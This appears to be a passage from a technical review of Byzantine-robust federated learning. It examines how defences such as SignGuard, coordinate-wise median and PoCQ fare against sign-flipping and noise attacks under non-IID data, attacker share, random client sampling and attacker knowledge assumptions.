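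SignGuard did worse here than in its original tests. When nodes sent gradients on non-IID CIFAR-10 data, its average accuracy over the attacks was 44.5%, compared with 51.1% for plain averaging and 61.0% for the coordinate-wise median. When nodes trained for several passes before sending an update, its accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 56.8% for averaging and 71.0% for the median. So a detector's ranking can depend on how much local training nodes do before each update.

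All these tests gave attackers a large share of the network. A 20% share means four compromised members in a consortium of 20 hospitals, which is conceivable, but 200,000 compromised devices among a million phones. When Zhang and colleagues raised the share on MNIST from 10% to 48%, accuracy averaged over four leading defences fell by about 15% under noise and 35% under sign-flipping. Estimates of harm therefore depend more on the assumed share for sign-flipping than for noise.

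The tests also had every node take part in every round, whereas a server with many phones usually draws a few at random. If it draws ten nodes from 100, and five of the 100 are Byzantine, about 58% of rounds include no attacker, 34% include one, and fewer than 1% include more than two. Attackers who negate their updates would therefore almost never have the majority they need to reverse a median-based test.

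Random selection affects the two attacks differently under plain averaging. With identical honest updates, negation by 5% of the nodes leaves an average of 0.9g over many rounds, whether the server uses all the nodes or only ten. This is much milder than in the PathMNIST tests, where four of 20 nodes would leave 0.6g. Noise, however, gets worse with fewer participants because each message has more weight. Its average variance per round is the Byzantine fraction times σ² divided by the number of participants:

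| Set-up | Average signal under negation | Noise variance under the Gaussian attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PathMNIST tests, 4 of 20 Byzantine | 0.6g | 0.01σ² |
| 5 of 100 Byzantine, all take part | 0.9g | 0.0005σ² |
| 5 of 100 Byzantine, ten drawn per round | 0.9g | 0.005σ² |

Sampling ten nodes brings the noise variance back to half its level in the PathMNIST tests, even though the Byzantine fraction is only a quarter as large. Laboratory results may therefore overstate the harm from plain negation in a large network much more than they overstate the harm from noise.

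The assumption about what attackers know is also generous. Xu and colleagues let attackers see every honest gradient. Abed and colleagues did the same for the three hidden attacks, although PoCQ never reveals all the updates to any node. An attacker can add noise to its update or negate it without seeing the honest gradients.

Real networks also make honest nodes harder to recognise. A phone with a tenth as many images as the others takes a tenth as many training steps per pass, so its update can fall below PoCQ's lower size limit in every layer. A node with three times as many images can exceed the upper limit. Random selection slows the reputation system. If a new node takes part in one round in ten, it takes about 30 rounds to accumulate the three rejections that would suspend it.
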